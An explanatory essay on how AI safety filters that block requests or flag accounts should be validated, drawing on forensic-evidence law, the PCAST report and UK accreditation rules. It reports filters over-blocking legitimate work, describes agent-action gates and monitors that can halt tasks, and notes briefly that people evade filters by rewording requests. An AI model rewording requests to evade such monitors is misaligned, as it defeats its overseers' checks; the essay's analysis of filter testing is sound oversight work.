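# Validation standards for AI safety filters that block actions or flag users

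## What safety filters decide and how their errors are counted

A safety filter is an automated system that checks a request, an output, an agent's action or an account against a policy and triggers a consequence when it finds a violation. Companies that offer AI models to the public depend on these filters because there is far too much traffic for staff to read. Some consequences are slight, such as a chatbot declining to answer or a weaker model answering instead. Others are serious, such as a company closing an account or reporting its owner to the police. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*.

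Every filter sometimes stops harmless things and sometimes lets harmful ones through. What someone must know about a filter before acting on its output depends on what the filter decides and how often it errs. The usual ways of stating error rates are easy to misread.

### Four kinds of filter

Here, a *block* stops a single request, output or action, while a *flag* marks a person or an account and leads to a review, a warning, a ban or a report. One company may do both, using several tools at once. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, for example, lists classifiers, reasoning models, file matching and blocklists among the company's methods, and penalties that range from a warning to loss of the account.

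Most users encounter filters as classifiers that screen prompts and answers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that has learned to sort content into categories, such as allowed and not allowed. Anthropic runs one for biology on its model Fable 5. When it fires, the user's request goes to a less capable model, Opus 5. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and it expected this to affect many harmless users. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier on more detailed rules, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its own tests. Some legitimate work is still diverted on purpose. Anthropic's rules cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, so when the classifier sends a vaccine researcher's request to the weaker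 model, it is following the rules, and by the company's definition this is not an error.

A gate on an AI agent checks the agent's actions before they take effect. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and editing files. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask for approval before acting outside it. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, a separate reviewer agent can replace the human who would otherwise approve the request. The reviewer returns a decision and a rationale, and after a denial the main agent must find a safer path or stop and ask. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which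 approved 713 and denied 7. After the seven denials, the agent continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

A mistaken denial of that sort does little harm, but errors by other monitors can do more. OpenAI added classifiers to its Astra model that monitor the model's reasoning and actions and can halt a task outright when a developer's own software is calling the model. OpenAI warns in *Path to Astra* (2026) that these classifiers may occasionally stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

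Systems that flag accounts look at a person's conduct over time as well as at single messages. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles suspected violence. Automated tools flag an account or a conversation, then trained staff read it in context and dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because automated systems can pick up a worrying signal without capturing intent. A post on OpenAI's user forum, *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, may describe such a failure. The writer, a cybersecurity recruiter, claims that OpenAI closed their account for "Cyber Abuse" after they pasted in the résumés of candidates for offensive-security jobs. The claim is unverified but plausible, because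 a résumé for a job simulating attacks can read much like discussion of real ones.

File matching has the narrowest job, which is to detect copies of known files. Companies use it against child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains the technique, perceptual hashing. Software computes a digital fingerprint of an image or video and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse material. Slightly altered copies, such as resized or compressed ones, still match. New images are not on any list, so companies need a classifier that predicts what an image shows to detect them. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 12,614 reports based on matches and 2,018 based on its classifier for new material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American nonprofit that collects such reports.

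A match and a classifier's flag can have the same consequence. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), its child safety team reports every instance to NCMEC and immediately bans the account. But the evidence differs, because a match links the file to one that somebody has already examined, while a classifier's output is a prediction about a file that perhaps nobody has examined.

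### From input to consequence

When a user uploads an image to a website, the site's software can send it to OpenAI's moderation service for developers, which returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of several categories, such as self-harm or violence. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a still from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence.

The filter acts when a score exceeds a set threshold. *OpenAI moderation guardrail*, Mozilla.ai's documentation for software that wraps the service, gives a default threshold of 0.5 for the highest score in any category. The film still scores above that, so the software marks it as invalid. The site then decides what to do, such as hiding the picture, sending it to a moderator, or counting it against the user's account. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision to block.

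Whether a block is an error depends on the policy of the place where the filter runs. When a classifier correctly detects violence in a picture, blocking the picture is probably correct on a site for small children but an error on a forum for film historians. The *reference label*, the answer that a tester treats as correct, therefore has to come from that policy, because a test against another policy would not measure the filter's errors there.

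A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation only if about eight in ten items with that score are violations, which someone has to check. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibrating.

Lowering a filter's threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless content, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better classifier reduces both errors. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of cybersecurity requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably benign, so that it misses fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. That may well be reasonable when a wrongly blocked request is answered by a weaker model, but it would be much harder to defend if the user were banned.

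### Counting the errors

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are violators. Its filter catches 80% of the violators and wrongly flags 0.4% of everyone else. (The 0.4% is not a fanciful number: Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives that rate for harmless actions that its coding agent's gate blocks.) Each user falls into one of four cells:

| | Violators | Harmless users | Total |
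|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 80 | about 4,000 | about 4,080 |
| Filter does not flag | 20 | about 995,900 | about 995,920 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Four quantities come out of this table, and they differ mainly in what one divides by.

- The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are real violations: 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that the filter wrongly flags: about 4,000 in 999,900, or 0.4%.
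- The **miss rate** is the share of real violations that the filter lets through: 20 in 100, or 20%.
- **Precision** is the share of flags that are correct: 80 in 4,080, or about 2%.

Roughly 98 of every 100 people this filter flags have done nothing wrong, although its false positive rate is well under 1%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless users who get flagged. A reviewer deciding on a ban needs to know the filter's precision, which is the share of flagged users who are violators.

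The general formula follows from the top row. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of violations the filter catches (one minus the miss rate) and f for the false positive rate. A randomly chosen user is a violator whom the filter catches with probability sb, and a harmless user whom it flags with probability f(1 − b). Correct flags as a share of all flags are therefore

precision = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

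With the numbers above, sb is 0.8 × 0.0001 = 0.00008 and f(1 − b) is 0.004 × 0.9999, or about 0.004. The filter therefore produces about fifty false positives for every true positive.

A vendor could truthfully call this filter "99.6% accurate", because it leaves 99.6% of harmless users alone and sorts 99.6% of all users correctly. A filter that never flagged anybody would sort 99.99% of users correctly, since it would be wrong only about the 100 violators. When nearly everyone is harmless, overall accuracy almost entirely measures how the filter treats harmless people, and it doesn't show how many of them the filter wrongly flags.

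Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the filter stays the same. With s and f unchanged, precision rises to 17% at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and to 67% at 1 in 100. On a test set in which half the cases are violations, it would be 99.5%, so precision measured on a balanced test set is nearly useless for predicting precision on live traffic. To reach even 50% precision at the original base rate of 1 in 10,000, with the same catch rate, the filter would have to cut its false positive rate to about 0.008%, or one harmless user in 12,500.

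Figures from real deployments need the same care. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier for new abuse images, which it announced in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that the new tool would flag 48% fewer images than the existing one while finding about as many abusive ones, and that its flags were about twice as likely to be right. The two claims are consistent, since the same number of correct flags divided by 52% as many flags gives a precision 1.9 times as high. But they don't show how high the precision is, because it could have doubled from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

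Reviewers at fal, an early user of the tool, confirmed 72% of the tool's high-confidence flags as new abuse material. At invideo AI, another early user, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are not directly comparable. The companies have different users and so presumably different base rates, fal counted only high-confidence flags, and whether a flag leads to a ban depends on the company's penalties as well as on what the image shows.

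An error rate also depends on what counts as one case. A false positive rate of 0.4% per user is very different from 0.4% per message. If a filter checks every message and its errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block. Real errors are probably not independent and are likely to cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles a violation, such as nurses asking about overdoses, so the average rate understates how often the filter wrongly blocks them.

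The table is also hard to fill in, because staff review only the flagged users in its top row. Their review gives an estimate of precision, but it cannot find the 20 missed violators among the 995,920 users nobody has examined. Anthropic's 2,018 classifier reports, for instance, do not show how many new abuse images its classifier missed.

### How much anyone can know at present

Outsiders can rarely fill in the table. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which covers a version of the moderation service that scored the film still, reports one number per category. This number summarises how well the scores separate violations from harmless text across all possible thresholds. On data available in September 2024, it ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The document gives no false positive rate and recommends no threshold,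 so a developer who chooses a threshold of 0.5 cannot work out from it how many harmless posts the site will block.

Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, observes that filters get far less scrutiny than the models they govern, and that for a long time outsiders saw them only through unexplained refusals. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* counts fewer than five commercial classifiers for new abuse images, and argues that their vendors have little incentive to publish rigorous results because they have so few rivals and the test data is illegal to possess. However, OpenAI (2026) issued a model card with its new image classifier, with sections on precision in live use, performance across demographic groups and known limitations.

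Older fields have already had to decide how much evidence a method needs before anyone relies on it. Courts and scientists have done this for forensic laboratories, which turn ambiguous inputs, such as a smudged fingerprint, into findings that can send someone to prison. Regulators have written accuracy rules for automated screening, in which software checks large numbers of people against a list or a set of criteria. Forensic work is less like a safety filter in its base rates, because police often bring a laboratory a suspect whom other evidence already points to. A filter that scans every account may start from odds like the 1 in 10,000 above, and screening usually starts from low odds too, since most of the people it checks have done nothing wrong.

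## What courts and forensic scientists require of a method

A judge deciding whether a jury may hear a fingerprint examiner has much the same problem as a company that is about to let a filter ban people. In both cases, those who will act on a technical finding about a person cannot check it themselves. American courts have written down what they require in such cases, and in 2016 a panel of scientists worked out what evidence would meet those requirements.

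### The Daubert factors and Rule 702

The modern test comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1993. Two families blamed a morning-sickness drug for their children's birth defects, and the lower courts had rejected their experts because other scientists did not generally accept the experts' methods. The Supreme Court held that this test was too narrow and told trial judges to examine the methods themselves. It suggested that they consider:

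- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential error rate, and whether there are standards that control how people use it;
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Court meant these as a guide and not a checklist, and it named no error rate that would be too high.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which governs expert witnesses, requires the side that calls an expert to show that, more likely than not, (a) the expert's specialised knowledge will help the judge or jury, (b) the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, (c) the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods, and (d) the expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those principles and methods to the facts of the case.

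The "more likely than not" standard was already law, but it was added to the text of the rule only in 2023. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), many courts and litigants had been treating the rule's requirements as questions of weight, meaning that the judge admitted the testimony and the jury decided how far to believe it. The amendment makes clear that the judge must first find that the testimony more likely than not meets the requirements. Like those courts, a company that switches on a filter and waits for appeals to reveal its errors leaves the checking until after the method is in use.

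### What PCAST counted as proof

Rule 702 requires reliable methods but doesn't specify what would prove a method reliable. In a September 2016 report, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advised President Obama, tried to answer that question for forensic science. The report reviewed seven feature-comparison methods, in which an examiner judges whether a sample from a crime scene, such as a fingerprint or a bullet, matches one from a known source.

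PCAST distinguished two meanings of "reliable". A method has *foundational validity*, which PCAST tied to requirement (c) of Rule 702, when empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same answer again), reproducible (other examiners get the same answer) and accurate enough for its intended use. *Validity as applied*, which PCAST tied to requirement (d), concerns the case at hand. The examiner must be able to use the method well, must have done so in that case, and must not claim more for the match than the studies support.

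A filter can do well in tests and still be unreliable in a particular case. Strong results on English chat messages don't show that its classifier was reliable when it flagged someone's account over a message in Tamil, or when an engineer had set the wrong threshold.

Most of the seven methods are what PCAST calls subjective, meaning they depend heavily on human judgement. A scientist can check a method made of defined, measurable steps one step at a time, but can't check an examiner's judgement that way. PCAST therefore wanted a *black-box study*, which gives many examiners many problems with known answers and counts how often they are right. The problems have to resemble real casework, the examiners must have no hints about the answers, and the people running the study should have no stake in the result. PCAST (2017) added in an addendum to the report that such a study validates a method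 only within the range of problems it tests.

Most safety filters are software, but those built on neural networks have no list of steps that a scientist could check one by one. In terms of objectivity, they are therefore much closer to a fingerprint examiner than to a weighing scale.

Forensic scientists offered PCAST other grounds for trusting their methods. One was that fingerprints, shoes and so on are unique. That may be true, but it doesn't show how well an examiner can match a partial print from a door handle. They also cited long experience. PCAST answered that experience helps people apply a valid method properly but cannot show that the method is valid. Examiners rarely learn the truth about a case independently, so they can make the same mistake for thirty years. Similarly, accreditation, certification and manuals can show that a laboratory follows its procedure, but not that the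 procedure gives right answers.

Microscopic hair comparison had all of this behind it, including a century of papers by anthropologists. Then an FBI study in 2002 ran DNA tests on hairs that FBI examiners had found indistinguishable under the microscope in real cases. In 11% of them the hairs came from different people. (In the terms used for filters, this puts the precision of those matches at no more than 89%. It is not a false positive rate, because the study started from the matches.)

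### The fingerprint and firearms studies

PCAST found two well-designed studies of latent prints, the often smudged and partial prints that people leave on surfaces. In a 2011 FBI study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints. A 2014 study by the Miami-Dade police had 109 examiners. PCAST found only one well-designed firearms study, which the Ames Laboratory carried out for the Defense Forensic Science Center in 2014. In that study, 218 examiners each made 15 comparisons to decide whether cartridge cases came from a particular gun.

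The figures below cover only comparisons in which the two items came from different sources and the examiner reached a conclusion. The last column gives the upper 95% confidence bound, roughly the highest error rate consistent with the results.

| Study | False positives | Comparisons | False positive rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 | 3,628 | 0.17% | 0.33% (1 in 306) |
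| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 42 | 995 | 4.2% | 5.4% (1 in 18) |
| Ames, firearms | 22 | 1,443 | 1.5% | 2.2% (1 in 46) |

PCAST concluded that fingerprint analysis is foundationally valid but has a substantial false positive rate, probably higher than many jurors would guess. It judged that firearms analysis did not meet the standard for foundational validity, mainly because a single study cannot show that a result is reproducible.

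The two fingerprint studies show why that matters, since their error rates differ by a factor of about 25. Part of the gap may come from clerical errors, such as writing down the wrong finger, which could explain 35 of the 42 errors in Miami. Excluding those 35 lowers the Miami rate to 0.7%, with an upper bound of 1.4%. This gives a better measure of how well examiners read prints, but it understates the risk to suspects, because a clerical error that implicates someone does as much harm as a misread print. Likewise, a software bug that flags a user's account does as much harm as a mistaken judgment by the filter.

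The firearms error rate also depends on whether undecided comparisons are counted. The Ames examiners declined to decide in 735 of the 2,178 comparisons between different guns, about a third. Including those comparisons in the total lowers the false positive rate from 1.5% to 1.0%. The same choice affects error rates for filters that pass doubtful cases to a human reviewer, so a vendor who quotes an error rate should say which cases are in the denominator.

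Study design can matter even more than counting. Many older firearms studies used a closed set, in which the gun that fired each bullet was always among the choices, so examiners could work partly by elimination. PCAST found that such studies had understated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. The nearest equivalent for a filter is probably a test whose harmless examples are all obviously harmless, such as requests for cake recipes. A filter that passes this test may still block a toxicologist's legitimate questions about poisons.

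### The objections and the 2017 reply

In comments dated the day PCAST released its report, the FBI agreed that forensic science needs high standards and more research, but objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and presented them as scientific ones. It complained that PCAST had not said how many black-box studies a method needs or why some existing studies did not qualify, and had left out many published studies that seemed to meet the criteria. The FBI also rejected the claim that only proficiency testing can establish validity as applied, a claim it considered at odds with a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report.

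Many forensic organisations also objected that a discipline could establish its validity without a black-box study, although they valued such studies. A group of fingerprint specialists who work on national standards worried that black-box studies would use up scarce research money and displace research on what examiners do when they compare prints. The equivalent group for firearms defended set-based designs, of which the closed set is the extreme case, arguing that real examiners often begin by sorting a pile of ammunition. The hair specialists conceded that nobody knew their error rate but denied that this made the discipline less scientific.

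PCAST replied in an addendum. It had asked for the missing studies and received more than 400 citations from 26 respondents, but it had already reviewed the vast majority of these papers, and none changed its conclusions. The Justice Department, which had made the same accusation as the FBI, told PCAST in December 2016 that it had no additional studies to offer. PCAST said that there should be at least two good studies of a method. None of the organisations that thought testing unnecessary had proposed another way to establish how often a subjective method is right. The defence of set-based studies did not persuade PCAST either, because examiners testify that a bullet came from a specific gun, which is a different task from sorting ammunition.

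It conceded that once black-box studies have validated a method, research money is probably better spent on developing a more objective replacement than on further black-box studies.

The FBI had a point about the criteria. Requiring two studies is a convention, people can disagree about what makes a study well designed, and PCAST itself said that the acceptable error rate depends on context. But these disagreements are about how much testing is enough, so they don't help defend a method that nobody has tested. The hair specialists held that a field can be scientific even if its error rate is unknown, which is very hard to defend when someone's liberty depends on the result.

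### A standard that weak tests can meet

Software that replaces an examiner still needs to be tested. When a DNA sample contains material from several people, their profiles overlap and parts may be missing. *Probabilistic genotyping* software models the mixture and produces a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA if the suspect contributed, divided by its probability if the suspect did not. The analyst still estimates how many people contributed.

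In 2016, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology found good evidence for software that interprets DNA mixtures, but only for mixtures of up to three people in which the person of interest supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A murder case in upstate New York that summer involved a sample well outside those limits. Two leading programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, gave different results on whether the defendant had contributed around 1% of the DNA. The judge excluded the evidence because there had not been enough validity testing, and the defendant was later acquitted.

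PCAST then met the developers of both programs. John Buckleton of STRmix agreed that the software needed empirical testing with different kinds of mixture. Mark Perlin of TrueAllele argued that it did not, because the mathematics made it impossible for his program to incorrectly implicate anyone. PCAST was not persuaded, because although the mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, a program also relies on assumptions about how DNA profiles behave, and wrong assumptions can produce wrong results. The same problem arises when a filter vendor defends a system by citing its design instead of its results.

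In 2020 the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published a written standard for this testing, ASB 018. It covers both the developer's tests and the *internal validation* that each laboratory must complete before using the software in casework. One purpose of internal validation is to find the software's operational range, meaning the kinds of sample on which the laboratory has shown that the software works acceptably. This testing matters because the software is widely used. STRmix's makers said in March 2025 that laboratories had used it in more than 690,000 cases worldwide.

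Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, examined whether a laboratory that meets the standard has tested its software well. They treated internal validations as audits and studied five publicly available reports, which came from laboratories of different sizes and covered different software versions and years. They concluded that all five could count as compliant with the standard's formal requirements. They then used the standard and its factsheet to work out what the standard's developers wanted an audit to achieve, from setting the scope to communicating the results, and compared this with what the laboratories had reported.

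All five audits fell short at every stage. The developers wanted tests of the whole system, including the people who operate it, but the audits mostly measured the narrow performance of the software. The developers also wanted laboratories to restrict the software's use where it had failed, but the auditors avoided describing errors as failures and set no such limits. Although the developers stressed documentation that outsiders could evaluate, the reports left out details that a reader would need to verify their claims.

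Jin and colleagues attribute this to how the standard is written. It leaves important terms undefined and treats the parts of an audit as separate items, so a laboratory can report errors in one part without drawing any conclusion from them in another. It also requires laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain matters, which they can do with little or no testing.

The five reports show that compliance does not guarantee good testing, but they are too few to show how common the problem is, and a laboratory may do more than it writes down. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted the software's compliance with ASB 018 and another body's standards in favour of admitting the evidence, since the existence of controlling standards is one of the Daubert factors. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, other federal courts looked at the tests themselves and excluded results because the samples lay outside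 the range that the laboratory had validated.

A standard for safety filters could easily repeat the mistakes of ASB 018. If it only required a company to "consider false positives across languages", the company could comply without acting on what it found. It would be better to specify the languages, the minimum number of cases in each, the error rate that counts as failure and what the company must switch off if a filter fails.

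### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 already applies when an expert uses an AI tool to reach an opinion, but it is unclear whether it applies when there is no expert. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, gives the example of facial recognition evidence from a witness who only pressed the button and does not know how the system works. An employee who forwards a filter's output to a court would be in a similar position.

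The committee agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule for such evidence. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) says the rule might cover, for example, a program's conclusions about DNA samples. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported that the judiciary's Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting, voted in June 2025 to publish the proposal, with only the Justice Department voting against. The proposal was published in August, and its text appears in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026). If a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and the same evidence from a human witness would fall under Rule 702, it would have to meet that rule's four requirements. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

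The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this practice. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this," according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad.

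They also disagreed about whether courts should admit AI evidence without an expert. In its May 2026 redraft, the committee adopted a presumption that the party offering the evidence must provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but in exceptional circumstances the court may rely on other proof. The draft's explanatory note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The redraft also replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence" and required advance notice to the other side.

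The note contains a list of matters for a judge to examine, and it would serve quite well as a list of questions about a safety filter:

- Are the training data representative of the population in the case?
- Has anyone validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case?
- What records does it keep, and can someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Have people independent of the developer evaluated it, and do they and the opposing side have access to it?
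- Has the opposing side learned enough about how and why it works? (Defendants' fights over access to source code belong here.)

The note says that if nobody can explain how a system works, the judge should in most cases find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the evidence can avoid this finding if an expert shows how the developers trained the system and if, for example, validation studies show a low error rate. Even in court, then, good measurements can partly make up for the lack of an explanation.

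The committee decided to put the redraft before technology experts in the autumn before sending it out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a submission from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes determining whether the rule was necessary at all as one purpose of the October 2026 symposium.

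Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. The committee met in Boston on October 15. The meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), but it is unclear whether the committee decided anything about the rule. An undated Law360 article, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School writes that the proposal did not survive its public comment period, in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). This is true of the published version, but the committee was still working on a successor in May.

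Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The rule against hearsay generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would close the gap by extending it to what an AI told them. Furman's committee agreed that the gap exists but had thought the hearsay rule a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI.

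### How far the comparison with filters goes

None of these rules binds a company that blocks a request or bans its own customer. They apply only if the filter's output reaches a court, as it may when a report to the police leads to a prosecution. PCAST's report likewise covered only evidence in court, not how investigators use forensic methods. An investigator may follow up a weak lead, and a flag that only causes a trained reviewer to read a conversation is such a lead, but a flag that closes an account by itself is more like a verdict.

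Courts set a high bar because they can send people to prison. Losing a chatbot account is a much smaller harm, which justifies accepting more errors from some filters, but those errors should still be measured. In one respect the banned user is worse placed than the defendant, who has a lawyer and a chance to question the expert.

Scale makes a bigger difference, and it mostly calls for stricter requirements. The filter in the earlier example catches 80 of the 100 violators among a million users. Even with a false positive rate of 0.33%, the upper bound from the FBI's fingerprint study, only about 2% of its flags would be right. In a criminal case where other evidence already makes it an even chance that the suspect left the print, an identification with the same false positive and miss rates would be right more than 99% of the time. An error rate that PCAST accepted for fingerprints could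 therefore be far too high for a filter that bans people automatically.

The studies would have to be larger too. Even if the examiners in the FBI study had made no mistakes in their 3,628 comparisons, the upper bound on their false positive rate would have been about 0.08%. That is ten times the rate at which half of this filter's flags would be right.

Filters are much easier to test than people. The Ames Laboratory had to recruit 218 professional examiners, while a company can run a classifier on 100,000 cases in an afternoon, and most of the expense is in establishing the right answers. But a study of many examiners averages over their individual weaknesses. The same classifier is applied to everyone, so if it misclassifies nurses' questions about overdoses as something worse, it will do so for every nurse. The variety in a filter test therefore has to come from the cases.

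No company could provide an expert for each of several million refusals, so the presumption in favour of one cannot apply, at least for ordinary blocks. Validation studies with a low error rate, which draft Rule 707 would allow as evidence in exceptional circumstances, can replace the expert. A company could produce them once for each version of the filter. For the rare decision that ends in a report to the police, it seems reasonable to ask for a person who can explain it.

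People who want to get past a safety filter can adapt to it. A burglar can wear gloves but can't change his fingerprints to exploit an examiner's weaknesses, whereas someone who wants help with malware can keep rewording the request until it gets through. A fixed test is therefore likely to understate the miss rate, and to understate it more as people learn what works. Harmless users have no such motive to adapt, so the false positive rate should be steadier, but only until the company responds to evasion by retraining the classifier or lowering its threshold. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, for example, earlier error rates no longer described the filter in use. A court can treat the foundational validity of fingerprint comparison as more or less settled, but a finding that a filter is valid has to specify the version tested and the date.

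PCAST wanted researchers to publish their data so that others could check the analysis, but evaders could use a filter's published test set to learn what gets through and adapt. Publishing child abuse images would also be a crime. A company can still give independent evaluators access under a licence, an arrangement mentioned in the note to draft Rule 707, and publish the results without the test cases.

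General acceptance and peer review, two of the Daubert factors, are much less useful for judging safety filters. General acceptance means little when each company runs its own filter under its own policy. Journal review is slow compared with how often classifiers change, though it can still help check the design of a test. PCAST's requirements apply best: error rates from cases with known answers that resemble the filter's real traffic, at least two sound studies, and no claims beyond the range those studies covered. Rule 702 also requires whoever wants to rely on the method to show all this beforehand.

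Validity as applied also carries over. For any serious decision, the company needs a record of which version of the filter classified which content, and at what threshold. Otherwise it cannot show that the filter that flagged a user was the one that passed the tests.

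## What regulators require of automated screening

Regulators can ask for proof before a tool goes into use, whereas courts usually examine a method only after someone has offered its results as evidence. In the UK, the online safety regulator may order a company to use a detection tool only if the tool is accredited. The EU lets companies choose their tools but requires them to publish figures on the tools' accuracy. US federal workplace drug testing is an older model, in which a positive first test never counts against anyone by itself.

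### The UK's power to require a detection tool

Section 121 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to order a social media, messaging or search company to use a particular tool against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) content. Ofcom calls such an order a Technology Notice. A notice can cover both public posts and private messages for CSEA content, but only public posts for terrorism content. The company may use the tool alone or together with human moderators, so a notice can lead to removals that no person has checked.

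Ofcom can require a company to use a tool only if the tool is accredited, meaning that Ofcom or a body it appoints has found that it meets minimum standards of accuracy. The Secretary of State, a government minister, approves and publishes those standards on Ofcom's advice. For child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA), Ofcom can also order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool that meets the standards.

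Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) explains what the regulator must do after accreditation before it can issue a notice to a company. It must get a report from a skilled person, warn the company and hear its objections, and be satisfied that the notice is necessary and proportionate. It must consider how common the illegal content is on that service, the effect on free expression, privacy and journalism, and whether something less intrusive would be enough. A notice can last up to 36 months and may require the company to let users challenge the removal of their posts.

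Ofcom sent the government its advice and a draft of the standards on 8 May 2026. The government published the final document, *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026), on 4 September. The minister could change the draft before approving it, so the pass marks and wording described here come from Ofcom's advice and may differ from the law.

### What a developer must show

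The draft has sixteen objectives under four principles. Technical performance covers error rates, the quality of the test data, consistent results and comparison with expert human judgement. Fairness covers bias and whether Ofcom and the companies likely to use the tool can understand its decisions. It does not cover whether the people whose posts are removed can understand them. Robustness means that the tool keeps working over time, on the devices and services it was built for, and when people try to fool it. Maintainability covers updates, monitoring and record-keeping.

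Developers submit documents in answer to a set of questions, and an assessor grades each answer. Robust and comprehensive evidence earns 5 points, evidence with notable limitations earns 1, and missing or misleading evidence earns nothing. The score for an objective or a principle is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. In Ofcom's draft, a tool needs at least:

- 80 for the objective on performance metrics;
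- 40 for every other objective;
- 60 for each principle;
- 60 overall, with maintainability counting for 10% and the other principles for 30% each.

If a share r of the answers earns 5 points for robust evidence and the rest earn 1 point for mediocre evidence, the score is 100 × (5r + (1 − r)) / 5, or 20 + 80r. A score of 80 therefore requires robust evidence on three quarters of the questions, 60 requires it on half and 40 on a quarter. A developer with only mediocre evidence would score 20 and fail every test. The overall pass mark is redundant because the overall score is a weighted average of four scores that must each be at least 60, so any tool that passes the other tests also passes this one.

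These numbers are scores for the developer's evidence, not error rates. A well-documented tool that wrongly flags 1% of harmless images could in principle outscore a badly documented one that wrongly flags 0.01%. On a service whose users post 100 million harmless images a day, the first tool would wrongly flag a million of them and the second 10,000. The draft requires the evaluation results to show that the tool can detect the content and suits the setting it was designed for, but it doesn't specify how many errors would make a tool unsuitable.

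Ofcom's illustrative questions indicate what the assessors will look for. The false positive rate is the only mandatory metric, but developers may be expected to report others, including the miss rate and precision. To get full marks on overall performance, a developer must have its results independently verified and must break down false positives by type of content, language and scenario where relevant. In-house results on limited data earn 1 point. Other questions cover how the developer handles unusual cases and sets thresholds, and whether the tool's confidence scores are reliable.

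The performance objective has five illustrative questions, so a tool could get full marks on four, zero on the fifth, and still reach exactly 80. Under the scoring formula, that zero could be on the question about overall performance, including the false positive rate. Ofcom would presumably not accept an application without a metric that it calls mandatory, and the final questions may differ, but a rule that nobody can pass with a zero on that question would remove the doubt.

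One question is about long-term studies of performance. Studies shorter than six months earn only 1 point, and Ofcom would prefer more than a year. That is sensible for software that rarely changes, but if a developer retrains a classifier every few months, no single version can have a year's record. The developer would have to show that performance held up across versions.

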